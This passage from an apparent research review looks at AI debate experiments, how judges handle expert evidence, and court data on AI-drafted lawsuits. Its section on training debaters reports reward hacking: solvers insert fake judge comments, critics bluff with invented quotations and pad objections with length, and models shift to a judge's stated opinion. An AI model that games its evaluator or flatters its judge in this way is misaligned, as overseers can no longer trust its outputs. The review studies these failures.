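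Judges who noticed the manipulation were no better than the others at finding the culprit. Thirty per cent of the judges who read a manipulated debate correctly named the manipulated side afterwards. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But about half of the manipulated arguments supported the right answer, so distrusting them led judges away from it about as often as towards it. Familiarity with the technique and experience of judging debates made no difference.

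Relying on physical evidence seems to have helped judges in one story, about a missing diamond necklace. Heel marks on the carpet pointed to the culprit, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Among judges who explained their decision, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. The pattern did not hold in every story. A judge could find this kind of evidence at the culvert but not in the flood statistics.

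### When a confident judge is right

The two October 2026 experiments had conflicting results on whether confident judges are more reliable. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges in the debate and discussion groups combined were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when they gave a confidence of 85 or more, which they did in just over a quarter of judgments. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges who chose either of the top two points on a seven-point confidence scale were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence also raised the odds of siding with the manipulated argument by 19%, although that result was only just significant.

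The subject matter may explain the conflict. Carro and colleagues asked questions about the real world, so some judges' confidence could have come from what they already knew. In the detective stories, the judges knew only what the debaters had told them, so their confidence had to come from the arguments. Neither experiment tested this explanation. If it is right, an inspector's confidence should be a better guide on planning policy, which inspectors know more about, than on hydrology.

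Rahman and colleagues' results fall between the two. Their judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when they reported confidence above 80%. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence was slightly more informative than that after debate and misleading after consultancy.

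This makes confidence-weighted voting risky in a real dispute. If judges are confident because one side's presentation was more polished, giving their votes more weight adds to that side's advantage.

### Debaters who argue against their own answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether AI systems argue less well for positions that differ from their own. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, for their positions on 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently across rewordings. The models then debated both sides before a weaker AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

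All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had given earlier. The researchers read this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. It usually chose the same side of a question whoever was arguing, with average agreement between 78% and 86%. When another model compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them, it rated arguments against the writer's own position as clearer and more relevant. So the experiment gives little reason to expect an AI system to write a poor objection for a resident whose case it would reject.

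When the researchers described a judge who leaned the other way, the models often switched to the judge's side before the debate began. An AI debater allowed to choose its position, as Irving and colleagues intended, could therefore choose the answer the judge wants to hear.

The AI judge favoured the second speaker when the debaters took turns, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues saw with people. The developer makes the last closing statement at an English inquiry, but these conflicting results don't show whether speaking last helps.

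### When a single critique is enough

Elasky and colleagues studied when an opponent helps a judge who can already see all the material. They used only AI judges. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The experimenters did not assign either side a position to defend.

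Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairs it made no difference. The three successful pairs differed from the other two in that the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check.

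In one of the failed pairs, the judge checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. With a critic, it summarised the disagreement instead of working out who was right. Levett and Kovera's mock jurors did something similar when an opposing expert made them sceptical of both experts. Both conditions held in three pairs and failed together in two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition is enough on its own.

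Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the openings gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant to match the critic's extra computing did not close the gap. The judge gained from an independent check, which more advocacy for the proposed answer did not replace.

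This suggests that for a checkable point such as the culvert, one good objection could help more than another hundred pages, provided the inspector goes to look. It also suggests that residents gain little from an AI system that is no better than the inspector at assessing the developer's model. However, programming problems have definite answers, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the same conditions matter in subjects without them.

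### Training debaters to win

The original proposal depends on training models to debate, but the models in the experiments described so far had no such training. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained AI debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the proposed answers became more accurate, but that the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

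Kenton and colleagues (2026) used harder problems and a more capable model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class. They compared a solver trained alone with one trained against a critic. The judge was a smaller model that did not learn during training. In this setting, reward hacking means winning the judge's approval without solving the problem.

The solver without a critic quickly learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its answers. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Rewarding correct answers directly raised accuracy to 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stable accuracy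 is more important than the higher peak, because researchers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the AI judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Length is therefore the only device with evidence of an effect on both people and an AI judge. The effect on the AI judge is clear, while the effect on people is large but uncertain.

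Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but rewarded them whenever the judge rejected the solution. By the end of training, these critics behaved just like those told to attack. A paid expert witness at an inquiry faces a similar conflict between instructions and incentives.

When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts, whereas Elasky and colleagues had found that further replies made no difference. This may be because their critics had not been trained to win, and replies matter most against a critic that bluffs.

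### Distance from a real inquiry

These experiments are closer than anything in the previous sections to a hearing in which both sides use AI, because AI systems wrote the arguments on both sides and, in three of the experiments, people without expertise chose between those arguments. Their main weakness is that the arguments were short. A debate in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment could contain about 600 words, whereas the two analyses in the flood-risk appeal would contain about 160,000, at 400 words a page. Some experiments hid the source text from human judges, but none tested what happens when the arguments themselves are too long to read in full.

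The experiments also match the advocates by design, usually by having the same model argue both sides. When different models debated each other in the 2025 experiment, o3 won more than 70% of the time, even though each model argued both sides of every question. A developer with a better model, or with a hydrologist to direct it, could have a similar advantage over residents with a free chatbot.

The debaters had no client telling them to leave out an unfavourable survey or paying them to stand by a bad argument. An invented fact could lose them a debate, but not money or a licence. The detective debates banned invented facts and presentation still affected verdicts, so a rule against false statements would not remove the problem that Liu and colleagues found.

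In other respects an inspector is better placed than these judges. Carro and colleagues' participants could not look anything up, and Liu and colleagues' participants expected to spend 15 minutes on the task, for $4.50 and a 50-cent bonus if they were right. An inspector has days, can visit the site, and must give reasons that the losing side will read. Being able to question the debaters may matter less than it seems, since Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy when they let an AI judge ask questions in a preliminary test.

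Newer models have surpassed all the named debaters in these experiments, including Claude Opus 4.5 and the Gemini model that Kenton and colleagues trained. The gap is widest for GPT-4, which failed to help Michael and colleagues' judges, and GPT-4o, which argued before Rahman and colleagues' judges. Current systems would probably find better evidence for the true side, which could raise accuracy, but they would also argue the false side better. Liu and colleagues' finding should stay current longer because it concerns how people read, which doesn't depend on the model.

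## Surveys and court statistics on generalist judges and technical evidence

The judges in these experiments were mostly students or members of the public. Professional judges have legal training and long practice at hearing disputes, so they might handle rival experts better. Their performance before AI is the baseline for measuring any change since. Nearly all the evidence on professional judges is American, and people wrote the technical material they assessed, so it bears only indirectly on hearings where both sides use AI.

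### The *Daubert* test

For most of the nineteenth century, almost any qualified expert could testify in an American court, and cross-examination was the main protection against bad science. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, describes how courts then tried to screen experts. In *Frye* (1923), a federal appeals court excluded evidence from an early lie detector because scientists in the field did not generally accept the method. Under that rule, a judge had to find out whether scientists in the field generally accepted a method, but did not have to assess the science.

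The Supreme Court changed this in *Daubert* (1993). Federal judges must now decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable, and the Court suggested four things to consider:

- whether the theory is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong
- the method's known or potential error rate
- whether other scientists have reviewed the work before publication
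- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

A method for estimating floods is falsifiable if river gauge readings could prove its estimates wrong. Its error rate could be how often its estimates for rivers with long records are off by more than a stated amount.

Later decisions extended the test to experts' conclusions and to technical fields outside science. Chief Justice Rehnquist complained that the test would turn judges into "amateur scientists". Most states have adopted at least part of it. However, judges rarely apply the test unless the opposing party asks them to, so poor evidence may go unscreened when that party has no lawyer or does not notice the problem.

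### What judges understood

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges about these criteria. Dillon reports the main results for the two most technical criteria.

| Criterion | Called it useful | Clearly understood it | Clearly misunderstood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | 88% | 6% | 35% |
| Error rate | 91% | 4% | 10% |

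Some judges thought falsifiability was about whether somebody had falsified the evidence. The judges could ask the interviewer for definitions, but only 16% asked what falsifiability meant, and one judge out of 400 asked what error rate meant.

Most answers showed neither a clear understanding nor a clear misunderstanding of falsifiability, so these figures do not mean that 94% of judges misunderstood it. Many of the judges may also have rarely needed the terms, since only a little over half came from states that followed *Daubert*. It is more worrying that so few asked for help, which suggests that many did not realise they needed it.

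Judges did better on forensic methods, a more familiar subject. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, summarised a survey of 164 judges who had attended courses at the National Judicial College. The judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people and lawyers did. They had sought out training, so they may know more than most judges.

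### Whether their decisions tracked quality

*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested how judges make decisions about expert evidence. State judges read about a psychologist who planned to testify about her own research in a sexual harassment case. In some versions, her study was sound. In others, it lacked a control group, allowed the experimenter's expectations to influence the results, or had a confound, meaning that a second difference between the groups could explain the result. The versions also differed in whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study.

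Seventeen per cent of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and neither its quality nor whether it had been published affected their decisions. Like the mock jurors who distrusted both experts, most of these judges would have rejected even the sound study, although the usual worry is that judges admit bad science. Some may have objected to this kind of evidence for reasons unrelated to its quality, which would leave little room for a flaw to lower the admission rate further.

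Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher and the confounded study lower than untrained judges did, but they were no better at marking down a missing control group or the risk of experimenter bias. In a later experiment by Chorn and Kovera (2019), described in the Association for Psychological Science review, judges tended to admit a psychologist's evidence whether or not the intelligence test behind it was reliable. Judges excluded most of the evidence in the first experiment and tended to admit it in the second, but in neither did the quality of the evidence affect whether they admitted it.

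*Daubert* did make judges more active. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compared surveys of federal judges from 1991 and 1998. Judges in the 1998 survey were more likely to examine expert evidence before trial and to limit or exclude it. But according to Dillon, only 8% of the exclusions in that research cited the *Daubert* criteria. More often, judges excluded evidence because they found it irrelevant or unhelpful, or found the expert unqualified. A lawyer can decide those questions without assessing the science.

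### Economics training and antitrust appeals

Antitrust law restricts mergers and business practices that reduce competition, and the parties often hire economists to argue about the effects. In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, Baye and Wright (2011) collected 714 decisions from 1996 to 2006. They called a decision complex if it contained any of 14 terms, such as "regression", "economist" or "expert report". At least one party appealed in 50.5% of the 222 complex cases and 26.2% of the 492 simple ones.

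Some of the judges had taken a basic economics course at George Mason University. Parties appealed 22.7% of the decisions by trained judges and 35.5% of those by untrained judges. After adjusting for year, case type, plaintiff type and court, Baye and Wright estimated that complexity raised the appeal rate by about 11 percentage points. Training lowered it by a similar amount in simple cases, although this estimate fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Training had no detectable effect in complex cases.

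The unadjusted gaps overstate both effects because the data include 73 decisions by the Federal Trade Commission's own administrative judges, none of whom had taken the course. Of these decisions, 57 were complex, and parties appealed 67, usually to the Commission itself. Excluding these 73 decisions lowers the appeal rate for untrained judges to about 28%, five points above the rate for trained judges. It also reduces the gap between complex and simple cases from 24 points to between 8 and 13. Baye and Wright report that their adjusted findings hold across two data sets.

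The study is also only weak evidence that training does not help in complex cases. Trained judges wrote only 97 of the decisions, and only some of those were complex, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Experience did not help noticeably either, but many of the judges had decided few or no earlier antitrust cases, so this result is weak evidence of what a specialist court could achieve.

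These judges had a good deal of help from the parties, but none appointed an independent expert in any of the 714 cases. Baye and Wright also cite an American Bar Association survey in which only 24% of 42 antitrust economists believed that judges usually understood the economic issues.

### Appeals and reversals as signs of error

Baye and Wright use appeals as a sign of error because the parties have their own economists, know when a judge has got the economics wrong, and must pay to challenge the decision. But parties also have more reason to appeal when more money is at stake. If an appeal costs £50,000, it is worth bringing with anything above a 5% chance of winning £1 million, but winning £100,000 would need better than a 50% chance. Complex cases probably involve more money, and Baye and Wright accept that their estimate may partly reflect this.

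They also had no measure of how good the lawyers were. Parties tend to settle clear cases, so the cases that reach a published decision are disproportionately close. An appeal may concern a point of law that has nothing to do with economics. An error that neither side notices will not prompt an appeal.

Reversals provide a second opinion, but usually from other generalists. American appeal courts overturn a ruling on whether to admit expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion, so many mistaken rulings will survive. Appeal courts reversed 13.6% of the trained judges' decisions that reached them, compared with 23.7% for untrained judges, but the first figure represents only three reversals in 22 appeals.

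In patent cases, trial judges must decide what the wording of a patent covers. Baye and Wright cite research by Moore (2001) and Chu (2001) which found that the specialist appeal court reversed these decisions relatively often. The reversals could mean that trial judges understand the technology poorly, or that the wording is ambiguous and careful readers often disagree. Moore found that appeal judges with technical backgrounds had the same reversal rates as those without, which fits the second explanation a little better.

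AI will make appeal rates harder to interpret. If it cuts the cost of the appeal in the example from £50,000 to £20,000, the party fighting over £100,000 needs only a 20% chance of winning to break even on average. Appeals could then rise sharply even if judges made no more mistakes than before.

### Choosing between experts without expertise

Philosophers have asked whether a lay judge could choose well between experts even in principle. Dillon sets out the argument of Scott Brewer, who considered four methods:

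1. The judge can assess the science directly, but this takes the knowledge that the judge lacks.
2. The judge can look for contradictions and other failures of general logic. Only a small share of experts' mistakes are obvious enough for a lay person to catch in this way.
3. The judge can watch how the experts behave. A persuasive manner has no particular connection with being right.
4. The judge can compare credentials. Somebody has to vouch for whoever awarded them, and opposing experts often have equally good ones anyway.

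Brewer concluded that a lay judge who faces two sincere and similarly qualified experts will on average do no better than "tossing a coin". He also thought such a decision illegitimate even when it is correct, just as nobody would accept a coin toss to determine whether a traffic light was red.

Proven success at the specific task is a better sign of expertise than any of these. Martire and Edmond (2017), in *Rethinking Expert Opinion Evidence*, criticise Australian courts for accepting training and experience instead. Their examples include Australian passport examiners, who until recently could get and keep the job without showing that they could match a face to a photograph. Experience teaches people little if they never find out whether they were right. A hydrologist who estimates hundred-year floods may retire before enough floods have occurred to check the estimates, so a test on rivers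 with long records is better evidence of skill than thirty years in the job.

AI drafting affects these signs unequally.

| Sign | What AI makes cheap | What still carries information |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Confident technical prose on any subject | Very little |
| Consistency | Removing contradictions from a document before filing | Agreement with outside records, such as a maintenance log |
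| References | Long lists of sources, some of them fabricated | Whether each source exists and supports the claim |
| Agreement | Several reports that reach the same conclusion | Agreement between people who worked separately |
| Credentials | A draft for a qualified person to sign | Whether that person did the work and can defend it |
| Tested performance | A description of a test | The results, if the other side can repeat the test |

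Courts are already seeing more fluent filings. In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), a federal judge who regularly notices AI-written prose in court papers also reports "better-drafted pleadings". This makes fluency a weaker sign of competence, which matters less when a judge is choosing between two competent hydrologists, who could both write well anyway.

Test results could become more useful because a party could run an AI flood tool on hundreds of rivers with known histories, which no human expert has time to do. The inspector would then need to understand only how often the tool had been wrong, although that still requires a better grasp of error rates than most judges in Gatowski's survey showed.

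### Following the reasons

One reply to Brewer is that a court doesn't need expertise of its own if it can recognize when an expert's reasons are good. For example, an inspector who could not build a flood model can still see that one is wrong if photographs contradict it. Dillon cites several scholars who are more optimistic than Brewer, including Vidmar and Diamond (2001), who found no evidence that juries are incompetent to evaluate expert testimony. Dillon is not persuaded by the common finding that jurors decide much as judges do, since both could decide badly.

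The reply also weakens some of the evidence against judges. Gatowski's judges answered questions by telephone, and Kovera and McAuliff's read a description of one side's expert. Neither set of judges heard an opponent point out the missing control group and explain why it mattered. The results are therefore better evidence of how judges assess an unanswered report than of how they assess one after hearing both sides.

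Baye and Wright's judges heard both sides, and complex cases still produced more appeals. Boudreau and McCubbins's maths experiments support this, since hearing reasons helped people with easy problems but not with hard ones. Brewer's comparison to a coin toss is therefore too pessimistic for the culvert, but it may be about right for the flood statistics.

### What judges report about AI

Researchers have begun to survey judges about AI, though not yet about the quality of technical argument. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) asked a random sample of 502 American federal judges how they and their staff use AI, and 112 replied. Most respondents use AI for work at least occasionally, and according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, many worry about fabricated material and losing their own skills. Judges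 with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer. If a judge uses AI to digest a party's AI-generated analysis, the judge's system may miss the same errors as the party's.

In October 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court surveyed 360 judges about court filings. About 80% of those handling civil, family and administrative cases had seen parties cite false or non-existent precedents, according to The Korea Herald's *About 80% of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026). The Indian news site Prokerala (2026) reported that 196 judges had encountered non-existent precedents and that 136 said lawyers had cited false material.

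Only ten judges reported false or non-existent academic publications. This may be because parties probably cite far fewer papers than precedents, but judges may also be missing some fakes. They know what a real precedent looks like and can search for it in minutes, whereas an invented paper on flood statistics could go unchecked at a hearing.

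## Court data on AI-drafted lawsuits

Case records can add to what judges report noticing in surveys by showing how many papers are filed, who files them and how the cases end. The figures below come from American civil courts, mostly federal ones, where researchers can follow millions of cases through official databases. Few of these cases depend on a technical question, and the databases don't record who used AI, so the figures are better for testing the economic models' predictions about volume than their predictions about accuracy.

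### How much work AI saves

The best evidence that AI speeds up legal drafting comes from randomized experiments. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had law students complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but graders who didn't know which students had used it found only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

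*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared students who had no AI with students who used one of two later tools. The tools were o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources and bases its answers on them. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), the 127 students came from two law schools, and both tools substantially improved quality in four of the six assignments.

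Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. For work of equal quality, an hour's work would take 40 minutes with a 50% gain and 26 minutes with a 130% gain. Vincent AI did not add fabricated material, and o1-preview deepened the students' analysis.

These savings are much smaller than the tenfold fall in cost used to illustrate the contest in pages. But the students already knew how to draft, and both systems date from 2024. Someone who could not write a complaint without AI would probably save far more. The trial also had no opponents or judges, so it measured how much effort the legal work took and how well it was graded, but not how it affected a decision.

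AI can also make reading faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised trial on debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded and the lender wanted to win by default. Reviewers were faster and more accurate with an AI assistant that highlighted and cited passages. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights direct readers to the original words, which they can then check.

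### The rise in people suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For most of that time, about 11% of cases involved a self-represented litigant (a party without a lawyer), but the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022 to 41,490 in 2025. A second official database shows a higher share throughout but a similar rise, from about 14% to 19.9%.

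The growth came from self-represented plaintiffs. The number of cases they brought roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Cases in which everyone had a lawyer did not decline, so most of the new plaintiffs probably didn't replace a lawyer with a chatbot, and many might not otherwise have sued.

Most of the new cases were of types that a person can start by writing a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit claims. Shah and Levy found essentially no rise in patent infringement and securities fraud cases. *The New Pro Se* reports a similar pattern, with the self-represented share of plaintiffs rising by 7.4 percentage points in civil rights cases and by 0.1 points in intellectual property cases. A generalist judge is most likely to face rival experts in patent and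 securities cases, so the rise has largely not affected the federal hearings that most resemble the flood-risk appeal.

It may have included some technical disputes. Shah and Levy classed cases as "simple" or "complex" by how often people represented themselves before AI, which is only loosely related to technical difficulty. The simple half includes medical malpractice and environmental cases, while the complex half includes car accidents.

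Vermont is an unusually clear example of how AI can bring people to court. Self-represented cases in its federal court rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from immigrants asking a judge to order the government to decide their delayed applications. They shared instructions online, and one widely read guide recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Leaving Vermont out lowers the national share for that year by only half a percentage point.

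### More activity in each case

A docket entry is one item in a court's log of a case, such as a motion, a response, an order or a hearing date. Shah and Levy counted the entries made in the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court than before AI, up from roughly 1,000 a quarter to 2,600. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, and the number of cases rose about 87%, which accounts for the rest of the increase.

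Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases where everyone had a lawyer. Shah and Levy describe the increase as symmetric and suggest that lawyers are using AI too. But they compare two sets of cases rather than the two parties in one case, so the figures do not show that defendants answered longer filings with longer filings. Some of the extra entries are also court orders and notices.

In the complex half, entries per self-represented case barely rose, from 19.0 to 19.2. Total entries rose by 82% because there were more self-represented cases, though these remained a small share of that half. AI may have helped people start these disputes without helping them do more once they were in court, or the disputes may offer fewer opportunities for extra motions.

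Judges do not have to read everything they receive. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes a federal judge who dismissed a self-represented case, saying "a litigant cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court". The article also describes a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently drafted with AI. The court struck most of them and dismissed the case. A lawyer at the defense firm thought the plaintiff would have recovered something if she had hired a lawyer.

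### Results when many cases are unfinished

Recent cases are hard to compare with old ones because many have not ended, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen, and the data stop in December 2025. Cases filed in 2020 would average twelve months. Of those filed in early 2025, only the six-month cases would have finished, so courts would seem to have become twice as fast.

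Shah and Levy correct for it by giving every case the same amount of time. They choose a window, usually 180 days, and drop any case filed less than 180 days before the data end. They then calculate

share resolved = cases that ended within 180 days / all cases with at least 180 days of follow-up

On this measure, self-represented cases finish no faster or slower than they did before the pandemic. Windows of 90 and 365 days give similar results.

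The mix of results has also changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Self-represented litigants won less than 1% of the time in both periods. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* treats the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as possible signs of improvement. But a dismissal, like a loss, usually leaves a plaintiff with nothing, and dismissals and losses together fell only from 79% to 76%.

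The entry model predicts that the success rate will fall if cheaper drafting leads people to file weaker claims, but these results show no drop. They also don't show self-represented litigants gaining much ground on opponents with lawyers, which would be expected if drafting had been their main disadvantage. Both conclusions apply only to cases that ended quickly. Disputes that reach rival expert evidence seldom finish within six months, so the correction removes most of the cases that would provide evidence about technical argument.

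### Whether AI caused the increase

Shah and Levy state that they have not identified a causal effect. Everyone gained access to the same AI systems at the same time, so there is no group of courts without AI to compare with, only earlier years. They argue that the break after 2022 would be hard to explain if AI had played no part. In all but six states, there were more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before AI, which makes a local cause unlikely but does not rule out a national cause other than AI.

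The economy is the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise in self-represented filings. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that self-represented federal filings also rose during the Great Recession. The article cites official court figures showing a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, when chatbots could not have been responsible. The usual reply is that the self-represented share stayed flat. Gough and Taylor Poppe studied filings since 1999 in *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* and found no dramatic rise in self-representation.

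Georgetown Law disputes that reply, arguing in its response to Shah and Levy that their own data show the share rising from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, with the number of filings up by 42%. The disagreement may come from the choice of database, since the two official sources give different levels. In *The New Pro Se*, which counts only plaintiffs, the share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year from 2008 until late 2022 and by about 3 points a year after that. But if Georgetown's figures are right, a recession can produce a rise almost as large as the recent one without AI.

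Two other facts fit poorly with hardship as the main cause. People who fall behind on their debts tend to be sued, so hardship should have increased the number of self-represented defendants, but that number fell. This is only modest evidence, because most debt cases go to state courts. Hardship should also have increased the share of self-represented plaintiffs whom the court excused from paying the filing fee in advance, but that share fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

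Georgetown Law adds that federal agencies cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left people to sue for themselves. That could explain part of the jump in 2025, but not the growth in the two years before. AI probably accounts for much of the increase, but nobody has measured how much.

### Finding AI text in complaints

To look for AI more directly, Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the 2026 figure is about 13% to 24%.

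The sample includes complaints filed by lawyers, although Georgetown Law describes it as filings by people without lawyers. Lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the documents in the archive it came from, so self-represented litigants are under-represented. If these litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher than 18%.

Georgetown Law also objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not include legal writing, and that AI detectors tend to flag people who write English as a second language. The older complaints partly address this because they serve as a test on legal documents, and Pangram produced one false alarm in 800. This test can't measure how much AI text Pangram misses, particularly after someone has edited it.

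*The New Pro Se* scores 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights and "other statutory" cases, on three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that AI systems overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It flags a complaint whose average rank on the three features is above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so the important figure is how far the flagged share rose above its earlier level. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, it rose 13.9 percentage points.

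The flag is therefore a clue to AI use, not proof of it. About 17.5% of completed cases that began with a freely written complaint were flagged. If the net increase of 13.9 points applies to these cases, roughly a fifth of the flagged complaints would have been flagged even without AI. Some unflagged complaints must also come from people who edited AI output or used AI only for research.

### More citations and more dismissals

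The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, leaving out those on standard forms.

| Measure | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where a judgment named a winner | 6.4% | 8.4% |

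The gap in dismissals is statistically significant, but the gap in wins is not, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear winner and the plaintiff won three of them. The extra citations evidently did not help these complaints succeed. The measure only counts citations, so a fabricated one would raise it as much as a real one. Federal judges also dismiss complaints that do not allege plausible facts, no matter how many cases the complaints cite.

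People who used AI may have had weaker cases, so their higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI made their complaints worse. Suppose 100 people would have sued anyway, and AI lowers their chance of dismissal from 54% to 49%. Another 100 sue only because AI makes it possible, and judges dismiss 73% of their cases. The dismissal rate for all 200 AI users is then 61%, compared with 54% for people without AI, even though AI helped the people who would have sued anyway.

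*The New Pro Se* says this kind of selection is probably part of the explanation. It also suggests that AI systems' tendency to agree with their users could persuade people that a weak claim is strong. Its author, Or Cohen-Sasson, told Law360 that the effort of drafting and a lawyer's warning used to stop weak cases, and that AI removes both filters.

Right-censoring probably exaggerates the gap as well. AI use grew over time, so flagged cases are more recent on average. The comparison includes only finished cases, and a recent case that has already finished is more likely than an older one to have ended in an early dismissal. Comparing complaints filed in the same month after the same number of days would remove this problem, but people who chose to use AI might still differ from those who didn't.

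AI can help someone whom lawyers have turned away. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before he and his son used AI to sue four universities for racial discrimination. He told Law360 that part of one suit had survived an attempt to dismiss it. That allowed part of the case to proceed but did not settle whether the claim was right.

### State courts

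State courts hear more than 90% of American civil cases, with simpler rules and usually lower fees, so Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported on complaints from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints that showed signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that the estimates exclude debt-collection cases.

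The Stanford researchers had to calibrate the detectors before using them, because one flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. They compared filings in which judges had found invented cases, where AI use was almost certain, with filings from before ChatGPT. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like the first group than the second. This method could miss well-edited AI-drafted complaints, because people who file invented cases may be unusually careless users.

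State case totals are a poorer guide. Civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. The National Center for State Courts does not know whether AI was responsible. AI seems unlikely to explain most of the 11% rise, since Pangram found AI text in only 1% of federal complaints from 2023. A rise in contract cases would also not necessarily mean wider access to the courts for individuals, since Georgetown Law points to evidence that companies filing debt-collection suits in bulk also use AI.

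### Access, accuracy and AI on both sides

These data are most informative about who gets heard, one of the four measures of a better decision. Many more people now bring their own cases to federal court, and those whose complaints look AI-written are more often newcomers. Some self-represented litigants get settlements, and the number of their cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, although the data don't show what the settlements were worth. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500.

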